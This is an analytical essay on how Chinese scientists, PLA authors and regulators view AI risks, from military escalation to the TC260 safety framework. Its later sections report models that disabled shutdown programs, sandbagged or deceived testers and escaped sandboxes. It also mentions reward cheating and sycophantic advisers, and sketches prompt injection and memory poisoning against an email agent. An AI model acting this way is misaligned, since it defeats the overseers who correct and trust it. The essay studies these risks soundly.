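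Fu published these remarks in 2025, so they don't include Mei's and Zhu's views on the results of 2026. Sun's remark now looks weakest, because AI writes most of MiniMax's new code. Mei's complaint about exaggeration may still be fair for many products, but it is harder to apply to AI as a whole now that models have solved major mathematical problems and sustained a hack for days. Zhu's doubt about the path to general intelligence holds up better, because success at mathematics and programming doesn't prove that a model can cope with the physical world.

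Americans and China's political leaders may also interpret new results differently. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans treat every safety incident and every solution to a big mathematical problem as a clue to whether AGI is close. He said China's political leaders don't start from that conclusion. Some Chinese company leaders do seem to be aiming for AGI. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

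Even an unreliable model can be dangerous. If a hacking agent succeeded in only 5 per cent of its attempts, no company would use it, but a criminal who could try it on 100 similar targets would have a better than 99 per cent chance of breaking into at least one, assuming the attempts were independent. Mei's objection to generalising from isolated successes is therefore much more useful to investors, who care about average results, than to people who protect hospitals, who have to worry about rare successful attacks.

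### Chinese models are not yet advanced enough

Asked on 17 September 2026 about American calls to slow down, Huawei's Eric Xu suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can feel the risks. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier* (2026) quotes him as saying that American developers have "massive computing power", so perhaps only they know how advanced their models are. In Huawei's own account, published on 5 October, he contrasts these with Chinese models, which he says are mostly open and whose progress is easier to follow. He also said that people must at least ensure AI does good and not evil.

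It is plausible that American developers encounter new risks first. Zilan Qian, quoted in *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026), agrees that "people at U.S. labs may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster. Writing rules for behaviour that no Chinese engineer has seen would also involve some guesswork.

But it doesn't follow that China should hurry. If its models are still too weak to be dangerous, its developers have time to prepare, and hurrying would leave them less of it. They can also learn about a danger from other people's reports without building a model that poses it.

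Companies are more likely to notice risks if they test for them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted it systematically. Lee cites a report that DeepSeek runs such tests internally without publishing the results. If the report is right, some Chinese developers may know more about these risks than Xu suggests, though others may be missing risks that testing would reveal.

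There are also early signs of trouble. Thorbecke reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, during a cybersecurity test by the American company Frontier Security. The incident was milder than the hack of Hugging Face, but it is the type of behaviour that Xu thought Chinese developers might not have encountered.

Huawei would profit from faster development, because it is China's main domestic supplier of computing equipment for AI. This is a reason for caution about Xu's advice, though he also said that Huawei couldn't make enough of that equipment to meet demand, so he has little need for more customers. The company also pays attention to safety. It expects as many as 900 billion active AI agents by 2035 and calls their security a crucial technology.

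Some Chinese companies draw almost the opposite lesson from being behind. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, told Thompson that they see themselves as fast followers who can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. That would be a reason to stay behind until the Americans have solved those problems. This strategy fails if the Americans keep their solutions secret or never find any, or if the solutions don't work on Chinese models.

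### Falling behind is the greatest risk

Chang Kung-ming, a commentator on the Taiwanese site Yam News, says many Chinese decision-makers see extinction as a long-term problem and technological backwardness as an immediate crisis. A country that falls behind would be weaker economically and militarily, and would have less say in writing the world's rules. If China slowed down alone, it might suffer these losses without making anyone safer, since American companies would continue.

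This is a real dilemma, and a simple model shows why. Suppose that each government gives every outcome a score:

- If both slow down, each gets 3.
- If both race, each gets 1.
- If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Each side scores higher by racing, whether the other holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). Both therefore race and score 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would get by holding back.

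The result depends on how much a lone winner gains. Sheehan thinks the dilemma is real but doubts that the first country to build superintelligence would get a "decisive strategic advantage" over its rivals. If winning alone is worth only 2, each side does better to slow down when it knows the other will, so the problem becomes how to check that the other side is slowing down. The danger of losing control also lowers the winner's score, because an AI that nobody can stop would threaten the country that built it too.

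Lee stresses that Chinese industrial policy aims for fast adoption of AI as well as fast model development. The government's "AI+" plan sets a target adoption rate for new smart devices and AI agents of over 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Factories can adopt existing models while developers slow down work on the next ones, so a slowdown at the frontier would set this programme back less than a general slowdown would, at least for a few years.

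Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, uses climate policy as a precedent for how China's priorities can change. He dates a turning point in China's attitude to the late 2000s, and argues that policymakers now care about the problem for its own sake, because energy security alone wouldn't explain why they work so hard to move away from coal, which China has plenty of. He thinks AI safety must likewise become a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand. But clean technology also gave China huge industries in electric cars, batteries and solar panels, and slowing AI development would not create comparable ones.

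### Jobs, fraud and content matter more

Many Chinese experts worry mainly about harms that are already visible. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, says industrial robots have displaced workers and that the benefits of technology don't trickle down to employment. Nie Huihua of Renmin University thinks AI benefits business owners instead of workers. Qi Xiangdong, who chairs a cybersecurity company, warns of data breaches and scams using faked video. In the remarks Fu collects, they focus on these harms without dismissing catastrophe.

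The case for focusing on present harms is that the victims exist, the evidence is available and some remedies are familiar, such as better unemployment insurance. Beijing's more immediate nightmare is people using AI to tear society apart, according to the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Companies also have a commercial reason to focus on nearer risks. According to Lee, breaking the rules on politically sensitive content can endanger a Chinese developer's business long before any catastrophe does.

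These pressures help explain the priorities but do less to justify them. Some work helps with both kinds of harm. For example, a company that records what its agents do can use the records to investigate a fraud or an agent's escape. But a filter for banned political content doesn't detect whether an agent is obeying its instructions.

Fear of mass unemployment also assumes very capable machines. AI that could replace most software engineers could do much of the work of building its successor, the process that worries Zheng Nanning. Anyone who expects AI to replace those engineers should therefore take Zheng's concern seriously. This argument doesn't apply to people who fear job losses from simpler machines, such as Cai's industrial robots.

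### Doubting the capability and doubting the danger

Some scholars doubt that AI will soon become very capable but still think it would be dangerous if it did. Gao Wen considers AGI distant but possibly fatal, and Zhu thinks language models are overrated but wants an AGI to have values that match people's. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts that isn't specific to China, suggests that this combination of views is common. In the survey, 42 per cent agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about, and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19 per cent agreed with both.

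Someone can also expect powerful AI and doubt that it is dangerous. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. A strong state could do this faster than most, but it would have to notice the problem first, and it couldn't unplug copies of a Chinese open-weight model in other countries.

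This confidence makes more sense for someone who expects AI to stop at about human level. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. The police already deal with clever human criminals, so they might hope to deal with a machine of similar intelligence, though unlike a human, the machine could make thousands of copies of itself.

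The four sceptical positions are partly compatible. An economist might think that language models are overhyped, that catastrophe is therefore remote, and that the government should concentrate on jobs. But if language models are overhyped, China loses less by falling behind in them, so Mei's argument does not support a race. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for instance, would slow some investment for reasons unrelated to losing control of AI. He warns provinces against "blindly rushing" into AI because they will duplicate one another's work and leave bad debts.

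New evidence would affect these people differently. If a Chinese AI agent escaped and attacked a hospital, Xu could no longer say that Chinese developers were too far behind to feel the risk. Tan's calculation about wasted money would hardly change. Someone who fears falling behind might want to build defensive AI even faster.

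## How do Chinese military publications treat the same risks?

Chinese military authors write about AI mainly as a way to win wars. They mostly treat its dangers as reasons it might fail in war, though some also fear that it will start wars or escape human control. Those fears seem much more common in some publications than in others.

### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA divides its modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanization provides modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, and informatization connects them through sensors and networks. Intelligentization (智能化) adds AI, which sorts the data, advises commanders and controls some of the weapons. Intelligentized warfare is war fought this way. Bresnick (2024) writes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that Xi Jinping called in 2017 for the third stage to be sped up, but that the PLA has kept its definitions vague.

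Much of the research concerns the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American think tank RAND, found Chinese work on almost every step. For example, after a satellite photographs a ship, one program could classify it as a warship or a ferry, another could track it, a third could predict what it will do, and a fourth could recommend a missile.

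Gao Kai and Chen Liang, of an air defence brigade, described a faster version in PLA Daily in January 2025. Commanders would no longer decide in advance which weapon attacks a target. Software would publish a live list of targets, compare the available weapons and assign the strikes itself, much as a taxi app assigns drivers. Removing the human step saves time, but it also removes a chance for someone to notice a mistake, such as a ferry identified as a warship.

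### Why the PLA sees an opening

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve". The phrase comes from racing, where a slower car may pass a faster one on a bend. Most of the experts Bresnick read thought the United States was ahead in military AI, whereas the fear in Washington is that China is ahead.

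At least one PLA writer also saw the opportunity as temporary. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022, quotes a 2016 essay by Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University. Hu wrote that an army can catch up in mechanization by buying new equipment, and in informatization by working at it long enough. But if it falls behind in intelligentization, he wrote, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might start before it does.

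Military authors know that today's AI has serious faults, but some expect them to matter less as the technology changes. Takagi (2025) reports one such argument from PLA Daily in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* In the early twentieth century, London had 300,000 horses, and their manure seemed an insoluble problem until cars replaced them. New forms of war may likewise make many old military problems irrelevant. But cars also brought crashes and exhaust fumes, so the comparison gives no reason to expect new forms of war to be easier to control.

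A few authors urged the PLA to slow down. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague idea of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". *The US Factor* found such caution rare.

### Four readings of the military literature

Researchers have surveyed Chinese military writing on AI several times. The table shows four of these surveys, including Bresnick's separate September 2024 review of articles on escalation.

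| Survey | What the researchers read | Dangers they found |
|---|---|---|
| Bresnick, technology | 59 journal articles, 2020 to 2022 | Untrustworthy systems, unstable nuclear deterrence, AI weapons in terrorists' hands |
| Bresnick, escalation | Over 50 academic articles | Crises that nobody can control, including nuclear ones |
| Takagi | About 370 PLA Daily articles on military theory from 2023, of which 132 mention intelligentization | Weapons that disobey, unintended first strikes, breaches of the laws of war |
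| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers, January 2024 to July 2025 | Poor data, false outputs, hacking, badly trained officers; little on escalation or uncontrolled AI |

The way the researchers chose their texts probably explains most of the PLA's apparent loss of interest in the worst dangers from the top of the table to the bottom.

Bresnick searched a Chinese academic database for seven pairs of terms. Six of them combined AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, so he was bound to find authors who write about nuclear crises. He then focused on 59 of the 130 relevant articles because they discussed obstacles to military AI. Wang and colleagues relied largely on engineering journals such as *Control Theory and Applications* and *Tactical Missile Technology*, where researchers working on problems such as flight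 paths for drone swarms have little reason to discuss nuclear war.

*The US Factor* draws on the same database as Bresnick's study and covers an overlapping period, but it examines articles with "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. These articles overwhelmingly call for urgent action, whereas most of the writers Bresnick cites expect AI to harm strategic stability. Chinese military writing can therefore seem worried or enthusiastic about AI depending on the search terms used.

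Some of the change is real, because the technology changed. Bresnick's articles date from before or just after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2023, PLA Daily authors were discussing how language models might write entire operational plans. They also complained that the models answer at random on military subjects missing from their training data. In 2024 and 2025, other authors wrote about hallucinations, in which a model presents false information as fact, and "information cocoons", in which officers see only what the AI selects for them.

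### Doubts about the machines

The most common worries are about whether AI would work in battle. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data to train AI systems on. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy also complained that some military data is still written on paper and seldom digitized. Exercises are less intense than combat, and a system trained on data from them may perform well in an exercise but fail when a real enemy behaves differently.

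Authors quoted by Wang and colleagues expect opponents to make the data worse by feeding Chinese systems fake signals, maps and videos. AI might therefore "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it. Others worry that AI will make mistakes no human would make, and that officers may miss these mistakes because they are hard to imagine.

To reduce these risks, military authors propose shared technical standards, better testing, more simulated data and courses that teach officers how to question an AI's advice. They admit that nobody can test a weapon in every situation where it might be used. These proposals would make accidents less likely, but their main purpose is to make the PLA fight better.

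In an interview, McBrien, Bresnick and Patja's *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (2024), Bresnick says he began his study partly because people in the United States kept telling him that China cares less about AI risks and will cut corners, but couldn't cite official documents or authoritative scholarship to support this. The articles he studied refute the idea that nobody in China's defence establishment thinks about the risks, but they can't show whether the PLA tests its weapons properly, because authors can express concern in print while their colleagues cut corners. The authors still favoured building the weapons, since they saw AI as the PLA's best chance of defeating a stronger opponent.

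### Can Beijing still control a crisis?

The articles on escalation challenge an older view that China can control how a crisis escalates. According to Bresnick, official PLA guidance from 2013 says that measured escalation can help achieve political goals, and Chinese theorists have long believed that Beijing can manage a conventional crisis and benefit from it. For example, China might send more ships to a disputed reef, extract a concession and then withdraw the ships.

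That strategy works only if leaders can stop when they want to, and AI may make battles move too fast for that. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote that widespread military use of AI would "further increase the uncertainty and uncontrollability of crisis outbreaks and escalations". Others feared that autonomous systems might push a crisis towards "infinite escalation".

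These warnings resemble those of the civilian scholars Qi Haotian and Xiao Qian. They carry some extra weight because they contradict established military theory, which is unlikely to please the writers' superiors. But Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its approach to crises. His two samples may overlap, so they don't count as independent confirmation of each other.

The later writing that Wang and colleagues reviewed contains a more political version of the argument. Shi Haiming and his co-authors, also at the National University of Defense Technology, warned in 2024 that autonomous weapons would make it easier for "an individual hegemonic country", meaning the United States, to intervene abroad. The reasoning is sound, since a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers has less to lose by attacking. It applies equally to a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but Shi and his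 co-authors warn only about the United States.

### Rong and Hu on AGI

Hu Xiaofeng returned to the subject in January 2025 in a PLA Daily article with his university colleague Rong Ming. Hu, who has held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large-scale computer war game. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) is unusual because it discusses several of the dangers that worry civilian scientists.

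Rong and Hu begin with the hope that AGI will prevent wars. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars result from mistakes about each side's strength or will, so better intelligence should mean fewer wars. Rong and Hu accept that AGI would prevent many such mistakes. But they also expect that it will make leaders overconfident and that its hidden reasoning will create new uncertainty.

Their most alarming claim is that AGI favours attackers so strongly that the best defence is to strike first. This resembles the "use it or lose it" dilemma that Qi describes for nuclear forces. Each side has a reason to attack first, even if both would prefer peace.

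Rong and Hu assert this advantage without demonstrating it. They expect AGI to give attackers fast swarms of autonomous weapons. But thousands of cheap drones scattered across a country are harder to destroy in one attack than a few large airbases. If enough drones would survive to hit back, the country can wait fairly safely instead of attacking first. AGI might also help an attacker find the hidden drones, so the advantage would depend on whether finding weapons becomes easier than hiding them.

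Rong and Hu then ask whether AGI could be the ultimate deterrent. They think AGI weapons will deter an enemy much less if a person has to approve every shot. If the weapons can fire on their own, people have given them power over life and death. The article refers to an experiment in which language models launched nuclear attacks in simulated crises, even when playing a neutral country. It credits the work to Cornell University, a mistake many press reports also made. The researchers were at Stanford and other American institutions, and Cornell only hosts the website where they posted their paper. Rong and Hu describe the result correctly, but may have taken it from the press.

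Rong and Hu argue that AGI would spread more easily than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons because it is easier to use and to add to existing weapons. They cite the rush by small and medium-sized countries to buy drones after recent wars. The comparison is only partly convincing, because training a frontier model costs far more than buying drones and also takes a lot of computing power. A country could avoid training its own model by downloading an open-weight one, perhaps from China, but Rong and Hu don't discuss this.

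Rong and Hu are least certain about loss of control. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he has never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent, and ask, without answering, whether people could truly control a powerful AGI. Zheng Nanning and other civilian scientists give a more detailed account of how control might fail. Rong and Hu also claim that AGI can never grasp the practical side of war, which is hard to reconcile with their fear of what it would do on a battlefield.

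Despite these risks, they do not suggest stopping. They want AI to stay under human control and "aligned" with human values, and tell readers to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously. The immediate task, they write, is to learn to work with it and to guard against a surprise attack by an enemy using it. Hu still feared that China would fall behind, but had come to fear AI itself as well. The article's translator found no visible follow-up in later PLA writing, which turned to practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models.

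### Flattering advisers

In June 2026 PLA Daily warned that AI could give commanders the answers they want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them, so the models learn to agree.

Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* quotes PLA Daily as calling AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear a "severe threat". The PLA Daily author expected it to cause miscalculations, needless losses and collateral damage. Suppose a commander favours landing troops at dawn and asks an AI to assess the plan. The AI plays down reports of enemy reinforcements, and the commander takes its answer as independent support.

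*Digital Yes-Men* (2025), an article in the journal *Global Policy*, had examined sycophantic military AI a year earlier. This precedent, like Rong and Hu's use of Hinton, suggests that Chinese and foreign authors share some worries because they read the same research.

An AI adviser that flatters its users has learned to pursue something its makers didn't want, as did the DeepSeek agents that cheated to earn rewards. PLA Daily treats this as a threat to good decisions in war, but doesn't suggest that a more capable system with the wrong goal might resist correction.

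The warning also weakens the PLA's favourite safeguard, that a human commander always has the final word. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Articles stating that people keep final authority over AI operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while all articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513. As a share of AI coverage, the assurances grew only from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent.

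PLA Daily articles justify the rule on the grounds that only a human can bear responsibility for war. But being responsible doesn't make a commander better informed. An officer can have full authority and still get very little help in noticing mistakes from an AI that agrees with every plan.

Experience might protect officers from this, but the PLA has lost many of its most experienced leaders. By January 2026, investigations and purges had removed five of the six members Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. Lim argues that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes machines will compensate for their weaknesses. This motive is a guess, and competition with the United States is enough to explain the interest in AI.

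Military authors evidently still disagree about how much to delegate to AI, as other officers have asked for more automation despite the PLA Daily warning. In August 2026 InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, summarised a Bloomberg report on the journal *China Military Science*. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, president of the PLA's Engineering University, wrote in the journal that algorithms should draw up the best plans and AI should automate decisions in real time. Another article in the journal proposed that people and machines make decisions together.

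### How civilian and military authors differ

The next table compares the military writing with the work of the civilian experts.

| Subject | Civilian authors | Military authors |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | A government mistakes a malfunction for an attack, or fears losing its nuclear weapons | Battles outrun human decisions, and attackers gain an advantage; some blame American weapons in particular |
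| Loss of control | AI improves itself, deceives people or resists shutdown | A weapon disobeys its operator, or an adviser misleads a commander; Rong and Hu also consider superintelligence |
| Proliferation | Hackers and terrorists misuse open-weight models, perhaps to make biological weapons | Cheap autonomous weapons reach more states and terrorists |
| Remedies | Hotlines, red lines, testing before release and limits on dangerous models | Human command, officer training, better data, technical standards and defences against enemy AI |

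Most of the differences in the first three rows may come from the authors' jobs. A biologist has more reason than a missile engineer to think about new pathogens. Military authors who write about strategy name many of the same dangers as civilians. The civilian scholars Ding and Jiang, writing about nuclear forces, recommended more AI in China's own early-warning systems, as a military planner might.

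Wang and colleagues offer three possible reasons for PLA authors' silence on the gravest risks: they may not care about or understand these risks, may discuss them only in secret, or may leave them to civilians. The first can't be true of all PLA authors, given Rong and Hu's article and the articles on escalation. Secrecy is a plausible reason for silence about China's nuclear command system, which an officer could hardly criticise in an open journal. Leaving the work to civilians would better explain why military authors say little about AI-designed pathogens.

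Political reliability is another gap. Wang and colleagues found no military articles on making AI follow the Party line, although the civilian regulator requires companies to test for this. They suggest the PLA may assume that its systems are politically reliable. If so, a lack of military articles on a risk can mean that authors consider it solved.

The difference in remedies seems more real. Civilian experts often want to restrict a technology or agree on rules with foreigners. The PLA authors usually propose improving the AI or the people who use it, even when they have described a danger that affects both sides. Better radar software might prevent a false alarm, but it can't reassure an American commander who doesn't know that China has it. However, officers have less freedom to propose foreign policy in public, so their articles may leave out measures they would support.

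A fairer comparison would use the same search terms in civilian and military journals from the same years. Researchers could also give civilian and military experts the same hypothetical crisis and compare their advice.

### What kind of evidence are these articles?

Journal articles are not doctrine, as Bresnick notes of those on escalation, and Wang and colleagues caution that academic research may not reflect what units do. *Science of Military Strategy 2020*, from the National Defense University, is more authoritative. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) describes how that text made intelligentized warfare the main model of future conflict. Military authors can therefore question particular uses of AI without changing the PLA's overall commitment to it.

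PLA Daily has more authority than an academic journal because it is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Lim says its articles show what the institution has repeatedly approved, not what officers privately believe. The many statements about human command are therefore good evidence of the PLA's public position, but they don't show how its systems work or how much time a commander would have to reject a machine's recommendation.

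Some of the samples also mix military authors with others. Of the 59 articles in Bresnick's sample, 20 were by authors linked to the PLA, 16 by researchers in the defence industry, 12 by academics at other universities and 11 by authors at other or unidentified institutions. Only about a third are clearly military, and Bresnick doesn't report each group's views separately. This matters less for his conclusions on escalation, because the clearest quotations on that subject come from PLA institutions.

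Foreign analysts decide which texts English-speaking readers see. Rong and Hu's article received little attention abroad for about a year, until a translator interested in AGI published it in full. It shows that senior military academics can raise these questions in print, but a reader who saw nothing else would think the subject was common in PLA Daily. Takagi avoided this problem by reading every article on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023. He counted 40 articles on AI in decision-making and 27 on unmanned weapons, but used only words such as "many" and "some" for those on the dangers. Counting how many of his 132 articles discuss loss of control, and how many do so in more than a sentence, would better show how common the worry is.

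## How do official documents and state media treat these risks?

China's civilian regulators keep a growing list of general AI risks, while PLA authors mostly ask whether AI will work in battle. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has updated it every September since. Each version treats loss of control as a more serious problem than the last. But when the head of an American AI company called for a worldwide slowdown on similar grounds in September 2026, China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering".

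### Guidance that can turn into rules

The internet regulator guides the framework, but many other organisations help to write it. China's cybersecurity emergency response team, CNCERT, organised the drafting of version 2.0. According to Sheehan and Singer, the acknowledgments list leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website, lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the regulator's own data and technology centre, and unspecified research institutes and companies. Where the framework matches the views of civilian experts, this may be because some of them helped to draft it.

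The framework is a technical document from a standards committee, so it isn't legally binding. Geopolitechs calls the first version a "toolbox". It argues that the regulator has not rushed to write further binding rules since those on generative AI, and uses the yearly update to keep its influence. Guidance is also much quicker to revise than a law. TC260 has produced three versions of the framework in two years, while China still has no general AI law.

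Companies have reasons to follow the framework anyway. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can use version 3.0 as a ruler to measure companies against. 华侨网, a Chinese-language site in Canada, reprinted his interview in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). TC260 also turns parts of the framework into standards. In January 2025 it published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out version 1.0, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect.

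So far these standards cover less than the framework does. A week after version 2.0 came out, TC260 issued guidelines on how companies should handle AI emergencies. They cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and grade incidents on four levels. The most serious level includes mass disinformation that threatens national security. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, the guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and don't mention loss of control.

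### Loss of control: from a future danger to a present fault

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) puts loss of control last in its list of risks, under ethics. The English text says "there is a risk" that AI will acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The Chinese text says only that such a future can't be ruled out, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

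In version 2.0, TC260 added that AI's intelligence might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap before any of this happened. It made preventing loss of control a governing principle of the framework, and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to China Daily, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new principle must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

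TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI "has already shown a self-accelerating trend", in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It adds that whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control "needs attention and vigilance". The Korea Times' summary of Thorbecke's column says that AI "may" show such a trend, but the Chinese phrase (已显现出) means that it already has. The framework's phrase 自我递归提升 is also very close to the term for recursive self-improvement that Qian found missing from Chinese laboratories' announcements.

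The other large change is that TC260's list of technical faults now includes, alongside hallucinations, models that exceed their permissions, hide their real abilities, deceive testers or refuse users' instructions. TC260 describes three kinds of case from industry reports. Some models rewrote or disabled the shutdown program so they could continue a task after being ordered to stop. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. A third group broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and entered a real outside system. TC260 names no company, but the last case matches the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents two months earlier.

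| Version | Where loss of control appears | What TC260 describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Last in the list of risks, under ethics | Future AI that copies itself and competes with people for control |
| 2.0 (2025) | Also a governing principle, and first in an appendix on trustworthy AI | A sudden leap in intelligence, followed by the same behaviour |
| 3.0 (2026) | The preface, a governing principle and the list of faults in models | Models that already resist shutdown, deceive testers and escape isolation |

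Moving the problem from ethics to engineering matters because a company can test an existing model for a fault but can do little about a distant possibility. However, TC260 relies on published reports and doesn't say that it has tested any Chinese model for these faults. "Attention and vigilance" is also a weak response to the danger in the preface, since it doesn't specify when developers should stop.

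The people who presented version 3.0 to the Chinese public hardly mentioned its most striking sentence, which concerns AI that improves itself. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, Wang Zhiwei of the regulator's technology centre called for regular tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described how companies' own assessments, outside checks and official spot checks would fit together. Wen talked mainly about agents. None of the three mentioned self-improvement, and the official notice did not mention it either. The speakers may consider it less urgent, or the broadcasters may have wanted subjects closer to viewers' lives.

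### Weapons, open models and agents

Version 1.0 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use CBRN weapons. Version 2.0 explains that models learn basic weapons knowledge from their very broad training data, and that retrieval, which lets a model look up documents while it answers, may help terrorists find more. TC260 calls this "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", but the phrase refers to the spread of dangerous knowledge rather than to humans losing control of an AI. Counting mentions of "loss of control" in the framework would therefore mix the two risks.

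Both versions tell developers to remove sensitive data on these weapons before training. The scientists who met in London in April 2026 recommended the same for biology. Removing the data limits what a model memorises, but does little to stop it from looking the information up. Version 1.0 also calls on developers to trace what customers end up using a system for. Developers can do this when the system runs on their own computers, but not when customers download the model.

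TC260 took longer to discuss open-weight models directly. Version 1.0 says only that a flaw in one model can pass to others built on it. Version 2.0 warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", which Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative discussion of these risks in China. They found the version's proposed remedy unsatisfying because it amounts to calling for stronger assessments of inherited flaws.

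Version 3.0 compares the weaknesses of open and closed models. People can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy. With a closed model, one company designs the safeguards, outsiders struggle to audit them and users can't adjust them. These criticisms are all fair, and they also suit a country whose companies publish their weights and compete with American companies that mostly don't. For misuse, though, the weaknesses of open models are more serious, because a terrorist can remove the safeguards. A closed model's safeguards may still stop a terrorist even if outsiders can't inspect them.

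Agents don't appear in version 1.0's list of risks. Version 3.0 gives them a section of their own, and a nine-page appendix sets out a framework for managing their risks. The section divides the dangers into four groups, which are easiest to see in an invented example, an agent that handles a company's email:

- **Identity and permissions.** The company lets the agent read every mailbox when it needs only one, so anyone who steals its password can read them all too.
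- **Planning.** A message contains hidden instructions, and the agent abandons its task to follow them.
- **Tools.** A plug-in that the agent uses to check invoices has been tampered with and approves false ones.
- **Memory.** An attacker plants a false bank account number in the agent's stored notes, and the agent pays money into it weeks later.

TC260 also says that an agent with a legitimate goal might break the rules, decide on its own to attack a computer system and carry out the attack. In a severe case, this could cause a large cyber incident without warning.

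The internet regulator and other bodies had already issued joint guidelines for developers of agents in May 2026. According to Reuters, these require developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. For the email agent, that might mean a record of every action, a person who approves payments and a way to cut off the agent's access. Recovery is the hardest part, because even a company that can restore deleted files can't take back a message that a customer has read. According to 央广网, Version 3.0 adds that companies should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal.

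### Xi on human control, and the security ministry on American models

Xi Jinping himself said at the World AI Conference in July 2026 that, with AI advancing so fast, people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". This English wording appears in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American group that worries about superintelligence. MIRI collected statements that show a Chinese wish to cooperate, so the memo is a poor guide to how often Chinese leaders talk about the danger.

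Xi called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. Version 3.0 repeats that list almost word for word in its principle on preventing loss of control. Officials who drafted text about this risk after July were following Xi's lead. "Human control" may mean something more specific to Chinese officials than to foreign scientists. Sheehan and Singer read version 2.0 as partly reflecting a fear that AI could escape human "and therefore the party's" control.

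Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in a government outlet on 13 September 2026, the day before version 3.0 came out. According to The Straits Times, the article described two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a serious danger to the computer systems that China's essential services depend on. Chen called for stronger AI security in all areas.

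Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and foreign colleagues had discussed the same kind of capability in April, in a joint statement published by Tsinghua AIR. They call AI cyberattacks a common threat and ask countries to prevent them together. The two views can both be right, because a model that finds flaws in every operating system endangers a Chinese power station whether a foreign intelligence agency or a criminal uses it. But they lead to different policies. Chen's argument supports stronger Chinese defences, and could equally support building a Chinese Mythos, while the scientists want developers everywhere to delay the general release of such models. Version 3.0 falls somewhere between the two, saying that AI's uneven development upsets the balance of cyber capability but not which country is ahead.

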